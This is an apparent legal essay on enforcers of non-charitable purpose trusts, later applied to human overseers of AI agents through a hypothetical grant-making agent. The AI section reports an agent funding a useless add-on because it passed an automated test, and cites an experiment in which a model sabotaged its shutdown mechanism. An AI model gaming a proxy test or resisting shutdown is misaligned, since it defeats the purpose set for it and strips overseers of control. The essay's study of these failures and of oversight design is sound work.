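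The Commission called enforcement the most significant objection. In an earlier discussion paper, it had proposed requiring every private purpose trust to have someone who could take action against the trustees, but by 2014 it had decided this was unnecessary. Scottish courts already let anyone enforce a public trust if they have an "interest to sue", meaning a practical concern that the trustees do their job. The Commission saw no reason not to allow the same for private purpose trusts.

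The Commission kept enforcers as an option because everyone who answered its consultation question about them wanted the role to exist. It renamed the role "supervisor" after several people pointed out that in parts of Scotland "enforcer" means someone who works for organised criminals.

The Commission therefore agreed with Hayton that a private trust can exist without a beneficiary, but it did not rely solely on one appointed person. Its answers also suit Scotland better than England. English law still limits how long a private purpose can tie up property, whereas Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court judge quoted by Brown and Iwobi, wrote that all Scottish trusts are "in essence, purpose trusts".

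To assess demand for purpose trusts, the Commission relied partly on experience abroad and partly on deals that Scottish businesses were probably already making. For example, trustees may hold assets as security in case a developer fails to finish a building. Nobody knows at the outset who will buy or rent the flats, so it is more natural to define the trust by its purpose than by its beneficiaries. The Commission found "no substance" in the concern that people would use purpose trusts to cheat their creditors, because the law already deals with debtors who give their property away.

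The building example is good evidence of demand but less useful evidence about enforcement. A buyer with an unfinished flat has a strong reason to sue, whether or not she is legally a beneficiary, but a newspaper trust may have nobody with so much money at stake.

The Singapore Academy of Law's *Report on the Enactment of Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts* (2021) reached a similar conclusion. The Academy's law reform committee recommended a separate statute that would require licensed trustees and purposes specific enough to show whether a given use of the money falls within them. Under the proposal, the Attorney-General, the settlor, the trustee and anyone with sufficient interest could enforce the trust, besides the enforcer.

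According to Jamieson and Chan, the committee saw growing demand from families and businesses for new ways to manage and pass on their assets, and thought purpose trusts would also help social enterprises raise capital. It was more worried than the Scottish Commission about settlors who give property away but keep control of it. It advised against letting settlors keep powers to change the purposes or replace the trustee, and wanted courts to be able to remove an enforcer. The committee accepted that the choice was "ultimately one of policy" and gave weight to Singapore's ambition to be a global centre for wealth management.

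Hong Kong has discussed the idea for longer. Two associations of trust practitioners proposed it in August 2007, according to a 2009 consultation paper put before the Hong Kong Legislative Council. The government set it aside for separate study because public opinion was divided and the change would be fundamental. The Law Society of Hong Kong recommended it in February 2022, in a wider paper on trust law. A month later, the Hong Kong Bar Association's *A Review of the Trust Regime in Hong Kong SAR* described the aim of that paper as making Hong Kong's trusts and trustees more marketable, and took no firm view on its policy. Brown and Iwobi found in 2025 that neither Singapore nor Hong Kong had enacted the proposal.

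England and Wales has not acted either. The Law Commission announced a project on modernising trust law in 2017, but the project stopped in 2023 without producing the planned scoping study. Brown and Iwobi, who want legislation, attribute this to limited resources rather than any objection in principle. They cite a survey by James Brown in which 53 per cent of solicitors said clients had asked for private purpose trusts in their wills, and 37.5 per cent said such trusts had gone ahead.

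All this shows that settlors want purpose trusts and lawyers want to sell them, but it isn't evidence that trustees carry out the purposes or that anyone stops them when they don't.

### Enforceable and enforced

A court can enforce a duty if it has a standard to apply, a claimant to hear and an order it can make. In practice, someone must also learn of the breach, care about it, pay a lawyer and get to court before the money is gone.

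If the enforcer of Nora Finch's newspaper trust had lived and the trustee had let the paper's biggest advertiser choose the editor, the enforcer could have sued. A judge could have told that the trustee had broken the terms, so the duty would have been enforceable. But the enforcer might have moved to Spain and stopped reading the Harbour Courier. He might have played golf with the trustee's managing director, or been unwilling to risk his savings on a lawsuit that would gain him nothing. A person who oversees an AI agent could fail in the same ways, since written authority to object does not ensure that they will check the agent's work or object.

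Hayton's supporters have a persuasive reply on whether a trust with an enforcer is valid. English law has never required that beneficiaries be likely to sue. It upholds a trust for a newborn baby, who cannot check the trustee's accounts. If a right to sue is enough there, it should be enough when an adult enforcer holds it.

But the baby will grow up and want her money, and until then her parents have an obvious reason to ask about it. The law can leave enforcement to beneficiaries because they usually have a strong interest in it. Chiok's main criticism of Hayton is that an enforcer lacks that interest. A fee, a legal duty or a belief in the purpose might replace it, but the argument from *Morice* gives no reason to expect this.

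The comparison with charities is weaker here too, because the Attorney General holds a permanent public office and England also has a charity regulator. A private enforcer may have no staff or budget.

The Scottish and Singaporean reformers proposed giving more people standing to enforce a trust. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them will know the trust exists. Wilde gives the example of a trust to persuade the people of Reading of a political viewpoint. A local election candidate who shares that viewpoint might benefit indirectly and want to enforce the trust, but may never hear of it. If several candidates did hear of it, they might each want the money spent in a different part of town.

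Some reform proposals make enforcement harder. Jamieson and Chan list confidentiality among the Singapore scheme's attractions for families, since only the enforcer would have access to information about the trust, "if at all". An enforcer who cannot see the accounts is unlikely to know when to use the right to sue.

The Scottish Law Commission would give supervisors full information but relied on trustees to keep the records. Cayman law requires STAR trustees to keep a record of the trust's terms, its property and every payment. The Commission first thought a similar rule would stop trusts from disappearing into "some kind of black hole", then dropped it as unrealistic for commercial trusts. It reasoned that without proper records nobody could enforce the purposes, and that this was "quite sufficient sanction". That may be true for an honest trustee, but a trustee who has misspent the money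 would benefit if nobody could enforce the trust.

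## The case that an enforcer cannot replace a beneficiary

An enforcer has no personal stake in the trust property, so critics consider it a poor substitute for a beneficiary. Some argue that a trustee cannot owe a real duty to a purpose, however diligent the enforcer. Others doubt that enforcers will act at all, or worry about creditors and other outsiders. A legislature can redefine a trust to allow duties to a purpose, but it cannot make an enforcer care about the trust, so the doubts about motive are harder to answer.

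### A duty owed to nobody

Lawyers usually pair a duty with a right. If Ben owes Ann £50, Ann has a right to £50. Paul Matthews applies this idea to trusts. An ordinary trustee owes duties to the beneficiaries, who hold the matching rights. The trustee of a purpose trust has nobody to owe a duty to, and appointing an enforcer doesn't change that, because the enforcer only has permission to sue. Morris agrees, and reports Matthews's conclusion that a trust would become something like a contract if people with no interest in the property could enforce it.

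The difference matters because a trust protects property better than a contract does. Suppose Nora Finch had paid a company to keep the Harbour Courier independent. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could take whatever was left of her payment, unless the company held the money as a trustee. In an ordinary trust, the money is protected because it is for the beneficiaries and should not pay the trustee's debts. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the creditors could fairly ask whose money it is.

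Matthews has some support from the courts. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1998), Lord Justice Millett described an "irreducible core of obligations" that trustees owe to beneficiaries, and said that if beneficiaries have no enforceable rights, "there are no trusts". But that case was about how far a trust's terms can excuse a careless trustee. The trust had a beneficiary and no enforcer, so the court did not need to consider whether an enforcer could replace a beneficiary.

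*Give the People What They Want?* (Smith, 2018), a lecture on offshore trust law, gives a more practical reason for wanting beneficiaries. American courts have often changed trust terms that required trustees to keep all the money in the settlor's company, because the beneficiaries could lose everything if that company failed. A purpose trust has nobody whose welfare could outweigh the settlor's wishes in this way, and the enforcer's job is to uphold those wishes.

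The best reply to Matthews starts with charities, whose trustees owe duties even though no individual has a private right to enforce them. Not every legal system defines trusts by their beneficiaries, either. Brown and Iwobi point to Quebec, where the Civil Code describes a trust as property that a settlor sets apart for "a particular purpose" and a trustee agrees to administer. They also cite Matthew Harding, who sees purpose trusts as a separate way of governing property that lawyers should analyse on its own terms.

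If Harding is right, Matthews has shown that a purpose trust differs from an ordinary trust, which is a good reason for English judges not to invent purpose trusts. But if a statute lets an enforcer sue and a court make orders, the trustee must obey those orders whatever lawyers call the arrangement.

### Forgiving a breach

A beneficiary has a right to enforce the trust and also a right to forgo enforcement, and Low (2018) argues in *Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts* that the debate has overlooked the second. Suppose a trustee holds money for two sisters and lends £5,000 of it to his brother, which the trust forbids, and the brother repays only half. If the sisters are adults, they may let the matter drop because a lawsuit would upset the family. Nobody else can object, because the sisters bear the loss.

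An enforcer who overlooks a breach gives up a right that he holds for the sake of the trust's purpose. Suppose the trustee of the Harbour Courier lets the paper's biggest advertiser block a story, and the enforcer says nothing because he likes the managing director. If the enforcer may stay silent for any reason, the trustee's duty lasts only as long as the enforcer wants it to. The two could then agree to ignore the trust's purpose, although neither owns the property.

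Low concludes that an enforcer cannot have a beneficiary's freedom to forgive, and must therefore owe a duty to enforce. But the trust has no beneficiary to whom the enforcer could owe this duty, and the enforcer can hardly owe it to the trustee. The enforcer's duty therefore has no matching right-holder, which is the same defect the enforcer was supposed to cure in the trustee's duty. Low calls such duties "untenable".

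On this view, charities avoid the difficulty because the Attorney General has a public-law duty, owed to the public, to enforce them. Some offshore legislatures have tried to copy this by making an official the enforcer of last resort, but Low thinks these arrangements are inadequate, partly because the Attorneys General of Jersey and Bermuda are allowed but not required to act. Low therefore expects purpose trusts to fail where the property is in an onshore jurisdiction, whereas Hayton expects English courts to recognise most foreign purpose trusts.

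The statutes do not settle what an enforcer may forgive, even where they impose a duty to enforce, as in Jersey. Brown and Iwobi find it unclear to whom a supervisor owes fiduciary duties under the *Trusts and Succession (Scotland) Act 2024* when there are no beneficiaries.

Low's argument is weaker if enforcers can have some discretion without complete freedom. Suppose the Harbour Courier's trustee overcharges the trust by £2,000 and a lawsuit would cost £80,000. An enforcer who accepts an apology and a partial repayment is looking after the newspaper, unlike one who lets the trustee off because they are friends. A court could tell the two apart by asking whether the enforcer decided for the sake of the trust's purpose, as it does with other people who hold powers for a purpose. This is a sensible test of what an enforcer may forgive, but somebody still has to complain when the enforcer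 forgives a breach for the wrong reason.

Morris reports that Low also asks why a settlor who has found someone reliable enough to be the enforcer doesn't make that person the trustee, or at least a co-trustee. This is a fair question, because English trustees must normally all agree before they act. A retired journalist who was a co-trustee of the Harbour Courier could refuse to sign the sale of its shares, but as enforcer he might not hear of the sale until it was over.

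But running a trust and checking it require different people. A trust company has the staff to keep accounts for decades, while the journalist can tell when an advertiser has been pressuring the editor. A co-trustee would also share responsibility for past decisions, and so might prefer not to reopen them. Low's question has more force when the settlor picks an enforcer with the same skills and friends as the trustee, because that enforcer is unlikely to notice anything the trustee has missed.

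### Who enforces against the enforcer?

Smith imagines a settlor who names Jane as enforcer. He argues that the trustee had no real duty before, because nobody could enforce it. He concludes that "all we have done is shifted the problem", because Jane can now make the trustee perform but nobody can make Jane act. The trustee still has to perform only if she chooses to insist.

Appointing somebody to supervise Jane would raise the same question about the supervisor. Morris adds that an enforcer and a trustee might conspire to steal the property. A settlor worried about that would need a second enforcer to watch the first, then a third to watch the second. Morris thinks such a conspiracy is unlikely, but does not see how the arrangement improves on a trustee who answers to beneficiaries.

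Beneficiaries avoid the regress because they bear the loss from any breach they ignore, so nobody needs to make them enforce the trust. Jane loses nothing by failing to act, which is a reason for the law to supervise her that does not apply to beneficiaries.

Every system of supervision, though, ends with somebody whom nobody else supervises closely, so the regress would count against all of them. For English charities that person is the Attorney General. A disappointed donor would find it very hard to force the Attorney General into court, yet lawyers do not conclude that charity trustees have no real duties. Smith's argument therefore can't show that a trust with an enforcer is impossible, though it does show that the settlor relies heavily on one private person.

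Some reformers would share that burden by letting more people sue, so that somebody else could act if Jane did nothing. In *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement*, Gillen (2016) recommends letting settlors name possible enforcers for every kind of express trust, including those with beneficiaries. Courts could also give other people standing unless the settlor indicated otherwise. The Scottish Act goes further and lets anyone with an interest in the trust's purpose go to court.

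In a 2023 critique of the Scottish bill, which Brown and Iwobi describe at length, Alexandra Braun argues that people with only a right to sue do not replace a supervisor with a duty, because they may choose not to use that right. The Scottish Act may therefore leave nobody watching the one person who must act, while many others are allowed to act but not obliged to. A different problem with Gillen's proposal is that a settlor who wants to avoid scrutiny could use the exception to keep everyone else out.

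### Why would an enforcer bother?

Smith also points out that Jane "gets nothing by enforcing." Suppose a trustee overcharges a family trust by £30,000 a year. A daughter entitled to half the income loses £15,000 a year, so she has good reason to hire a lawyer. If the trustee of a purpose trust does the same, the enforcer loses nothing, and suing would take up his evenings and probably end his friendship with the trustee.

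The law can reduce the cost of acting. Scottish supervisors will have the same protection and right to indemnity as trustees when they do their job, so they should not have to pay for a properly brought lawsuit themselves. But an enforcer who wins and recovers every expense is still no better off than one who never sued. Brown and Iwobi see the Act's lack of any penalty or incentive for supervisors as a central concern.

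One solution is to rely on somebody who already has money at stake. In *Enforcing Private Purpose Trusts*, Pawlowski and Brown explore using the residuary legatee, who was the person most likely to return to court under the order for the black mare in *Pettingall v Pettingall*. A judge made the same kind of order in *Re Thompson* (1934) for a gift to promote fox-hunting, where the residuary legatee was Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college.

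The college watching the trustee was a respectable Cambridge institution, but it stood to receive any money that the trustee did not spend on foxes. In a 1973 article that Morris cites, L. McKay made the general objection that a legatee in this position benefits if the purpose fails, because the money for the purpose comes out of the fund that the legatee hopes to inherit.

How much this matters depends on the breach. For example, a £200,000 trust might run a chess library in a village for twenty years, then pass whatever is left to the founder's niece.

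| What the trustee does | Effect on the niece's inheritance | Is she likely to complain? |
|---|---|---|
| Steals £20,000 | Falls | Yes |
| Pays twice the market price for books | Falls | Yes |
| Buys no books and keeps the library shut | Rises | No |
| Buys excellent books and opens every evening | Falls | Possibly, to stop it |

The niece would guard the money well but the library badly. She might even sue a trustee for doing the job properly, arguing that it cost too much. An enforcer with no money at stake would at least have no reason to hope the library stayed shut.

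McKay's point assumes that heirs care mainly about money, which is often but not always true. Wilde imagines a family whose Great Uncle Walt left £10,000 for a monument to Great Aunt Lulu. Some relatives might think it a waste and want the cash, while others might want to respect Walt's wishes or think that Lulu deserved it. But the second group would be good enforcers because they were fond of Walt and Lulu. That fondness doesn't depend on an inheritance, so a devoted friend could do the job just as well.

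Paying the enforcer could also give them a reason to act. Morris objects that if a court arranged payments to outsiders who enforce a trust, it would let in the enforcer principle "via the back-door". That is a good argument against English judges arranging payment, but not against a legislature doing so when it has already accepted enforcers. In practice, though, an annual fee rewards the enforcer for keeping the post, whether or not the trustee behaves. Making a negligent enforcer pay compensation would provide a stronger reason to act, although somebody would have to sue the enforcer.

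An enforcer can still be useful, since people do conscientious work for causes they believe in. But a settlor has to look for that commitment when choosing an enforcer and find it again in each successor.

### A fund that nobody owns

Smith's deeper objection would remain even if every enforcer did an excellent job. A man who keeps a valuable painting can decide what happens to it, but his creditors can make him sell it to pay his debts. If he gives it to his daughter, his creditors can no longer reach it, but hers may be able to, and he loses control of it. If he puts it into a purpose trust, neither set of creditors can take it, and the trustee still has to follow his plan. Smith calls the result "a fund of property that is unowned".

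Smith thinks people should not be able to give property away and still control it as if they owned it. An owner may burn his own Rembrandt, but if he puts it in trust for his children, an instruction to burn it has no effect, because it is no longer his and burning it would not benefit them. A trust set up only to burn the painting would be a purpose trust. Smith accepts that courts might strike down such a capricious purpose, but he is not confident that they would always have grounds to. He describes Delaware's statute as requiring only that the purpose be "not impossible of attainment".

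Smith is more concerned about purposes that sound reasonable. A Delaware settlor could apparently create a trust for "the protection of my family". The relatives might live on the money for years, yet none of them would have a right to it that a creditor could seize. Only the enforcer, not the relatives, could demand to see the accounts or sue the trustee. He sees little difference between this and a Cayman Islands STAR trust.

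Smith also describes an opposing "benign view". A person who wants to help lost cats or improve the alphabet has a harmless aim, and it seems harsh to defeat it because it falls just outside the legal definition of charity. He thinks this view is incomplete, not wrong. A defender could add that charities hold unowned funds too. But a charity must benefit the public, so everyone else gets something in return for the property being kept out of reach.

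The Scottish Law Commission relied on the existing law about debtors who give their property away. That law helps creditors when a man empties his bank account the week before a judgment, but not much when someone sets up a trust for his family while he is rich and his relatives run up debts twenty years later.

Braun applies the same criticism to Scotland. According to Brown and Iwobi, she warns of a "beneficial vacuum", in which property has no beneficiaries and neither the truster's nor the trustee's creditors can reach it. The removal of Scotland's remaining limits on tying up property is a significant concern for her, because it could make assets impossible to sell and trusts impossible to run. She also finds it unclear what counts as a "benefit", which every Scottish trust must provide, and expects this to reduce accountability.

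Brown and Iwobi reply by pointing to Scotland's existing rules on legality and public policy, and to section 48 of the Act, under which a court can redirect the property if the purpose becomes impossible, unlawful or inappropriate. They suggest that judges might use this power to move money from a purpose that helps nobody to one that does. This reply is only partly convincing, because the power is mainly for purposes that have gone wrong over time and might not cover one that was pointless from the beginning. Somebody also has to bring the case to court, so the answer to Braun's worry about accountability depends on the people whose reliability she doubts.

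The campaign group Transparency International UK fears that Scottish purpose trusts will let people hold companies and property anonymously and make the country a hub for dirty money. An enforcer offers little protection against such harm. If a trust's purpose is to hold shares in a company that launders money, a conscientious enforcer will make sure that the trustee holds them. For the same reason, someone who only holds an AI agent to its operator's purpose will not protect outsiders if that purpose is harmful.

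### Settlors who stay in control

A settlor can choose an obedient enforcer or take the job himself. The trustee would then answer to the settlor, whose control the trust was meant to end. Morris warns that settlors could use the role to keep extensive powers over property they have supposedly given away, which would make the trust a sham or an illusion.

Morris cites the High Court's 2017 decision about trusts connected with Sergei Pugachev, a Russian businessman pursued by creditors. As protector of the trusts, Pugachev could veto payments and investments and replace the trustees. Mr Justice Birss held that under these terms Pugachev had remained the real owner, so his creditors could claim the property. Pugachev was a protector rather than an enforcer, but an enforcer with similar powers would raise the same suspicion about who really owned the property.

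Smith gives an example from the Bahamas of a settlor who found his enforcer too independent. A wealthy client had a purpose trust with his son as enforcer. According to a 2012 newsletter from the law firm that advised him, the client worried that this gave his son too much power and exposed him to personal liability. The firm proposed a new kind of legal body, the executive entity, to the Bahamas Financial Services Board, and the legislature created it. Smith describes it as a legal person that "just does what it is told". It can act as an enforcer or a trustee, but it has no shareholders and cannot hold property.

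The problem was apparently that the son could have made the trustee carry out the trust even if his father objected. One client's complaint is weak evidence about settlors in general, but it suggests that some people who buy purpose trusts want an enforcer in name only.

Simon Gardner, whom Morris quotes for the opposing view, thinks of trusts as tools for carrying out an owner's wishes. On his view, the law should help an owner who wants to dispose of his property in an elaborate way. This is a reasonable defence of letting Finch decide what her newspaper is for, but a much weaker one of letting her keep deciding after she has given the paper away, since the trustee then has to follow her changing wishes instead of the purpose she wrote down. A rule against settlors acting as enforcers would remove the most obvious cases, but it would not stop an enforcer from privately taking instructions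 from the settlor.

### Crawford's proposals

*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* (Crawford, 2026) offers a way to accept much of this criticism without rejecting purpose trusts. Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was an enforcement institution, which made sure that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee, and was never a unified theory of human flourishing. In Crawford's view, the spread of purpose trusts is a systematic response to real limitations in the old rule. Modern law already permits trusts for animals, for cryopreserved human remains and for other non-charitable purposes.

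If the beneficiary principle exists to secure monitoring, the test for an enforcer is whether the monitoring happens. Matthews's question, whether anyone holds a right that matches the trustee's duty, then matters less. But the test is still demanding, because an enforcer named in the trust document fails it if they never look at the accounts.

Crawford's limiting case is a trust for the perpetual maintenance of an AI companion, a program that somebody talks to for company. Current law most likely permits such trusts, according to the article. The trustee spends the money on the AI companion, as with the mare in *Pettingall*, and the companion has no part in running the trust.

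Such a trust would be hard to police. In an invented example, a widow leaves £300,000 to keep her AI companion running after her death. Neighbours could see that a neglected mare was thin, but if the trustee replaces the companion with a cheaper program, there may be nobody alive who knows what the old one was like. When a mare dies, the money goes to someone else, whereas a program can run for as long as somebody pays for the computers. The enforcer would have to be technically competent and would need successors indefinitely.

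Crawford also objects to the direction of trust law. Drawing on feminist legal theory and on work about how law distributes wealth and power, Crawford argues that the law now gives less weight to protecting beneficiaries and more to the settlor's freedom. This shift pushes aside people who used to hold rights and concentrates discretionary power in trustees. It also raises the question of who loses when wealth goes to such purposes, since no living person can use the £300,000 that keeps the widow's program running.

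The trend affects trusts with beneficiaries too. *Fiduciary Governance Without Beneficiaries* (Crawford 2026) describes the growth of silent trusts, which limit what beneficiaries know, and of arrangements in which a proxy stands in for them. Both also reduce court supervision. A beneficiary who has never heard of the trust is no better at enforcing it than an indifferent enforcer, so critics should not compare enforcers only with alert, well-informed beneficiaries. Courts have resisted this trend in places. Smith cites a 2013 decision in which Bermuda's Court of Appeal held that a trust cannot give a protector the right to information and deny it to the beneficiaries unless a statute allows it.

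*Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem* proposes that lawyers reclassify and rename purpose trusts. It also proposes stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight for their trustees, and limits on how long these trusts can last and how many resources a settlor can dedicate to them.

Renaming these arrangements would largely satisfy Matthews, who objects that they are not really trusts. Smith and Low doubt that anyone will enforce the duties trustees already have, so stricter duties alone would achieve little. More oversight would address their concern most directly, provided the overseer is a public body or someone else with a lasting reason to pay attention.

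Caps and time limits respond to Smith's fear of a fund that nobody owns, and they limit the damage when oversight fails. If nobody checks on a £20,000 trust for a cat, the loss is small and will soon end. A time limit also puts the residuary legatee's self-interest to use. The niece who was happy to see the chess library shut would be a poor guardian of its purpose, but she could be relied on to claim the money after twenty years.

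## Applying the enforcer model to an AI agent

A company can give an AI agent a purpose and a budget and then lose interest in both. A designated overseer is a named human whose role is to hold the agent and its operator to the agent's stated purpose and limits. This person could enforce the agent's purpose the way an enforcer enforces a trust's.

No published proposal appears to apply the law on trust enforcers to people who oversee AI agents, and no court or experiment has tested the comparison made here. In the nearest work, Crawford writes about trusts that keep an AI companion running, and *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for building and auditing AI systems that must act with loyalty and care. The designer has to identify the people the system serves and assess their interests, which is difficult if the system serves a purpose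 instead.

### A grant-making agent

Suppose a software company called Pellworth launches an AI agent to make grants for accessibility software, such as programs that read web pages aloud to blind people. Pellworth gives the agent a budget of US$2 million, the login to a bank account and the ability to make temporary copies of itself to read applications. The agent's written goal is to fund free software that disabled people can use. The agent must not pay more than $50,000 to any one project, or anything to Pellworth's staff or their families. Pellworth names Joan Tranter, a blind programmer who used to work there, as the agent's overseer, but does not say what she may see or do.

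A year later, the founder who championed the scheme has left. The new managers keep the agent because closing it would look bad, and nobody opens its weekly reports. The agent has started to judge applications by an automated accessibility test. It has paid $50,000 to the maker of a browser add-on that passes the test perfectly but garbles the speech that blind users hear, and dozens of similar applications are waiting. The agent is not spending the money for the purpose Pellworth stated, although it has kept to its spending limit and nobody has stolen anything.

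### The parts compared

| Trust | AI agent | Pellworth's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The operator, when it sets the goal and provides the money | Pellworth |
| Purpose | Assigned goal | Funding free software that disabled people can use |
| Trust document | Written limits | At most $50,000 per project, and nothing to staff or their families |
| Trust property | Budget and credentials | $2 million and the bank login |
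| Trustee | The agent or its operator | The grants agent or Pellworth |
| Enforcer | Designated overseer | Joan Tranter |
| Court | Any body that can compel the operator | None yet |

The goal corresponds closely to a trust's purpose, and both need precise wording. Tranter can show that the add-on fails the goal because the goal includes software that disabled people can use. If Pellworth had written only "improve accessibility", the company could have pointed to the test scores.

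The written limits match a trust document less closely. A settlor who has given property away normally can't rewrite the terms, but Pellworth can change its agent's instructions in a minute, perhaps to favour software that works with its own products. Tranter could then hold the agent only to the new instructions, unless Pellworth had promised somebody to keep the old ones.

The legal status of the money also differs. Trust property is separate from the trustee's own property, whereas the $2 million still belongs to Pellworth. The agent controls the money only because it has the login. Pellworth can take the money back, and its creditors can claim it if the company fails.

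A Jersey enforcer can take the trustees to the Royal Court, but the overseer of an AI agent has no obvious equivalent. Tranter may be able to monitor the agent, but a court would have no obvious reason to hear her complaint that a company's software had funded the wrong add-on. She would need another body that can compel Pellworth to act, such as a regulator, or an arbitrator whom Pellworth has agreed by contract to obey.

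Pellworth could close most of these gaps by creating a real purpose trust. Law firms already suggest something similar for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that vote on decisions under rules written into software. A DAO may have no legal personality, which makes it hard to own shares or deal with regulators. Walkers' *Bridging the Gap* (2022) recommends a Guernsey purpose trust. The trust can hold the assets for the DAO's purposes, and the trust document can set out the DAO's voting rules.

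If Pellworth transferred the $2 million to a Guernsey trust company, the trustee could use the agent to choose grants, and Tranter, as enforcer, could sue the trustee. But few companies will set up a trust for every agent they run, so for most agents the overseer will have to do as much of an enforcer's job as possible without a trust.

### Is the agent or the operator the trustee?

The agent does a trustee's daily work. It reads applications, chooses between them and pays out the money. If the agent is the trustee, Pellworth is only the settlor, and Tranter's job is to watch the agent's decisions and correct or stop it when it goes wrong.

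But an agent cannot owe a legal duty. The Royal Gazette's *Lawyer proposes pioneering AI agent standards* (2026) reports that AI agents are generally not legal persons, so the humans and companies behind them remain accountable. It describes how Bourn Collier, a Bermuda lawyer, wanted an agent to do everything in one of his companies. Because directors must be human, he instead rewrote the company's governance documents to give the agent a defined role in its decisions. Treating the agent as the only trustee would also give Pellworth an excuse for what the agent does. Kolt (2026) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that companies may point to an agent's autonomy to avoid responsibility for its actions.

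If Pellworth is the trustee, the agent is a tool it uses. Tranter can then complain that Pellworth left software in charge of $2 million and ignored the results. This complaint is more useful to her because a company has assets and a reputation, and a court can give it orders. Pellworth also remains responsible if it replaces one agent with another. But Pellworth wrote the purpose as well, and a company that has lost interest may prefer to end the scheme rather than repair it.

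The best solution is to give the legal duties to the operator and direct most of the monitoring at the agent. Pellworth should have to answer for a bad grant, but Tranter will usually find it by examining what the agent did. If she had to approve every grant herself, she would be checking her own decisions. Asking her to do so is a version of Low's question about why the enforcer is not made a trustee. According to Mourant's *Guernsey*, the enforcer of a Guernsey trust must be a different person from the trustee.

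### Where the comparison fails

A trustee who misuses money may have to pay compensation and may lose clients. Kolt explains that such threats work badly on AI agents because the agents do not value money or freedom by default and feel no shame. Engineers could try to make an agent care about these things, but an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled someone else's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

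Kolt adds that the problem with human agents is usually motivation, whereas with AI agents it is often competence. Pellworth's agent paid for the add-on because it relied on a bad test, and threatening the agent would not have improved the test.

An agent can also copy itself, so it may be hard to tell which copy did what. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib imagine an assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and also calls on agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the agents had routed the connection through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the route. Tranter would face a smaller version of this problem if she told Pellworth to stop "the agent" while its copies were still processing applications.

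Agents act much faster than courts. Forty grants of $50,000 would use up Pellworth's budget, and the agent could send them all in a few minutes. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) complain that courts answer legal questions about agents slowly and only after the event.

Overseers can also be too slow. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough when they are irreversible and could leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It lists financial transactions and emails to outsiders among the actions that may need earlier checks. It recommends systems that hold an action for human approval while the agent continues with work that does not depend on that action. For example, Pellworth's agent could hold each payment for two days and read other applications in the meantime.

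In other ways an overseer could be better placed than an enforcer. Kolt notes that developers can read the reasoning that agents write out before they act, run experiments on agents, and make them keep detailed records automatically. A trustee who favours a friend is unlikely to write that down, and an enforcer can't rerun the decision with the friend's name removed. Tranter could ask Pellworth to give the agent the add-on's application again without the test score, to see whether the agent would still pay. The agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence than such a test because, as Kolt cautions, it may not reflect how the agent reached its decision.

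Operators can also make some breaches impossible. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use the law on human agents as a list of harms to avoid, then look for ways to prevent those harms through software design. They rely partly on application programming interfaces (APIs), which determine what requests one program can make of another. A trustee with access to a bank account can make a $60,000 payment even if the trust document forbids it, but an AI agent cannot make that payment if the bank's interface rejects every payment above $50,000.

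Kolt points out that stopping an agent can be expensive when important work depends on it. Some models have also interfered with attempts to stop them. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The most reliable way to stop an agent is therefore one that it cannot tamper with. If Tranter could get the bank to block the login, she would not need the agent's cooperation, and the block would stop its copies too.

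### Other ways to make somebody answer for an agent

Kolt starts from agency law, which governs the relationship between a principal, who delegates work, and an agent, who does it. Kolt uses this law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, without claiming that it already applies to them.

One problem is how far the agent's authority extends. An agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website must decide what to sell, to whom and how. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law, a human agent should infer reasonably what the principal wants. The agent also owes the principal loyalty, so it may not help the other side in a deal or use the principal's confidential information for someone else's ends. An agent normally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency. An AI agent that creates helpers raises the questions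 of whether it needs the human's consent and whether the helpers should report to the human or only to the agent that made them.

Because incentives, monitoring and penalties are poorly suited to AI agents, Kolt recommends changes to how companies design agents and how the law regulates them. Agents should serve a wider range of interests than a single user's. They should carry identifiers and keep logs, and outside auditors should have better access to the models behind them. Liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's point that operators might otherwise escape liability by failing to control their agents.

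Agency law relies on a principal who wants the work done properly. Pellworth, the principal here, no longer cares whether it is. Kolt asks whether some agents should advance "a more abstract purpose or set of values" instead of a particular person's interests, but leaves the question open. If they should, an overseer could give the work the attention that a principal is supposed to give it under agency law.

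*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two possible routes to accountability. The first would require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or company that answers for all its actions. But the law rarely holds people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent, and users who give very general instructions may have no reliable way to control what an agent does. Blycha and colleagues propose a register of this kind, with software that checks each act against the relevant legal rules as it happens.

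Hadfield and Koh's second route would make the agent a legal person that could sue and be sued. It would need its own assets, which a court could seize to pay damages. This would require new rules, which would affect how developers design agents and how people make contracts with them.

Either route could help a programmer whom the grants agent had promised $50,000 and never paid, but neither would do much for the blind users who received a useless add-on, because they had no right to a better one. If the registered person is liable only for damage, that person would owe nothing for a grant that does no good.

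Arbel and colleagues combine parts of both routes in the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and its owners' identities would be public. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate. The owners would give this certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions to other AI systems.

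The certificate would connect each action to a human owner, who would be responsible for any harm they could reasonably have prevented. Arbel and colleagues call this "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which distinguishes AI agents as actors with stable goals so that a penalty falls on the right one. They expect A-corps to produce this over time. AI systems need resources to achieve their goals, so the systems in charge of an A-corp's money would have good reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

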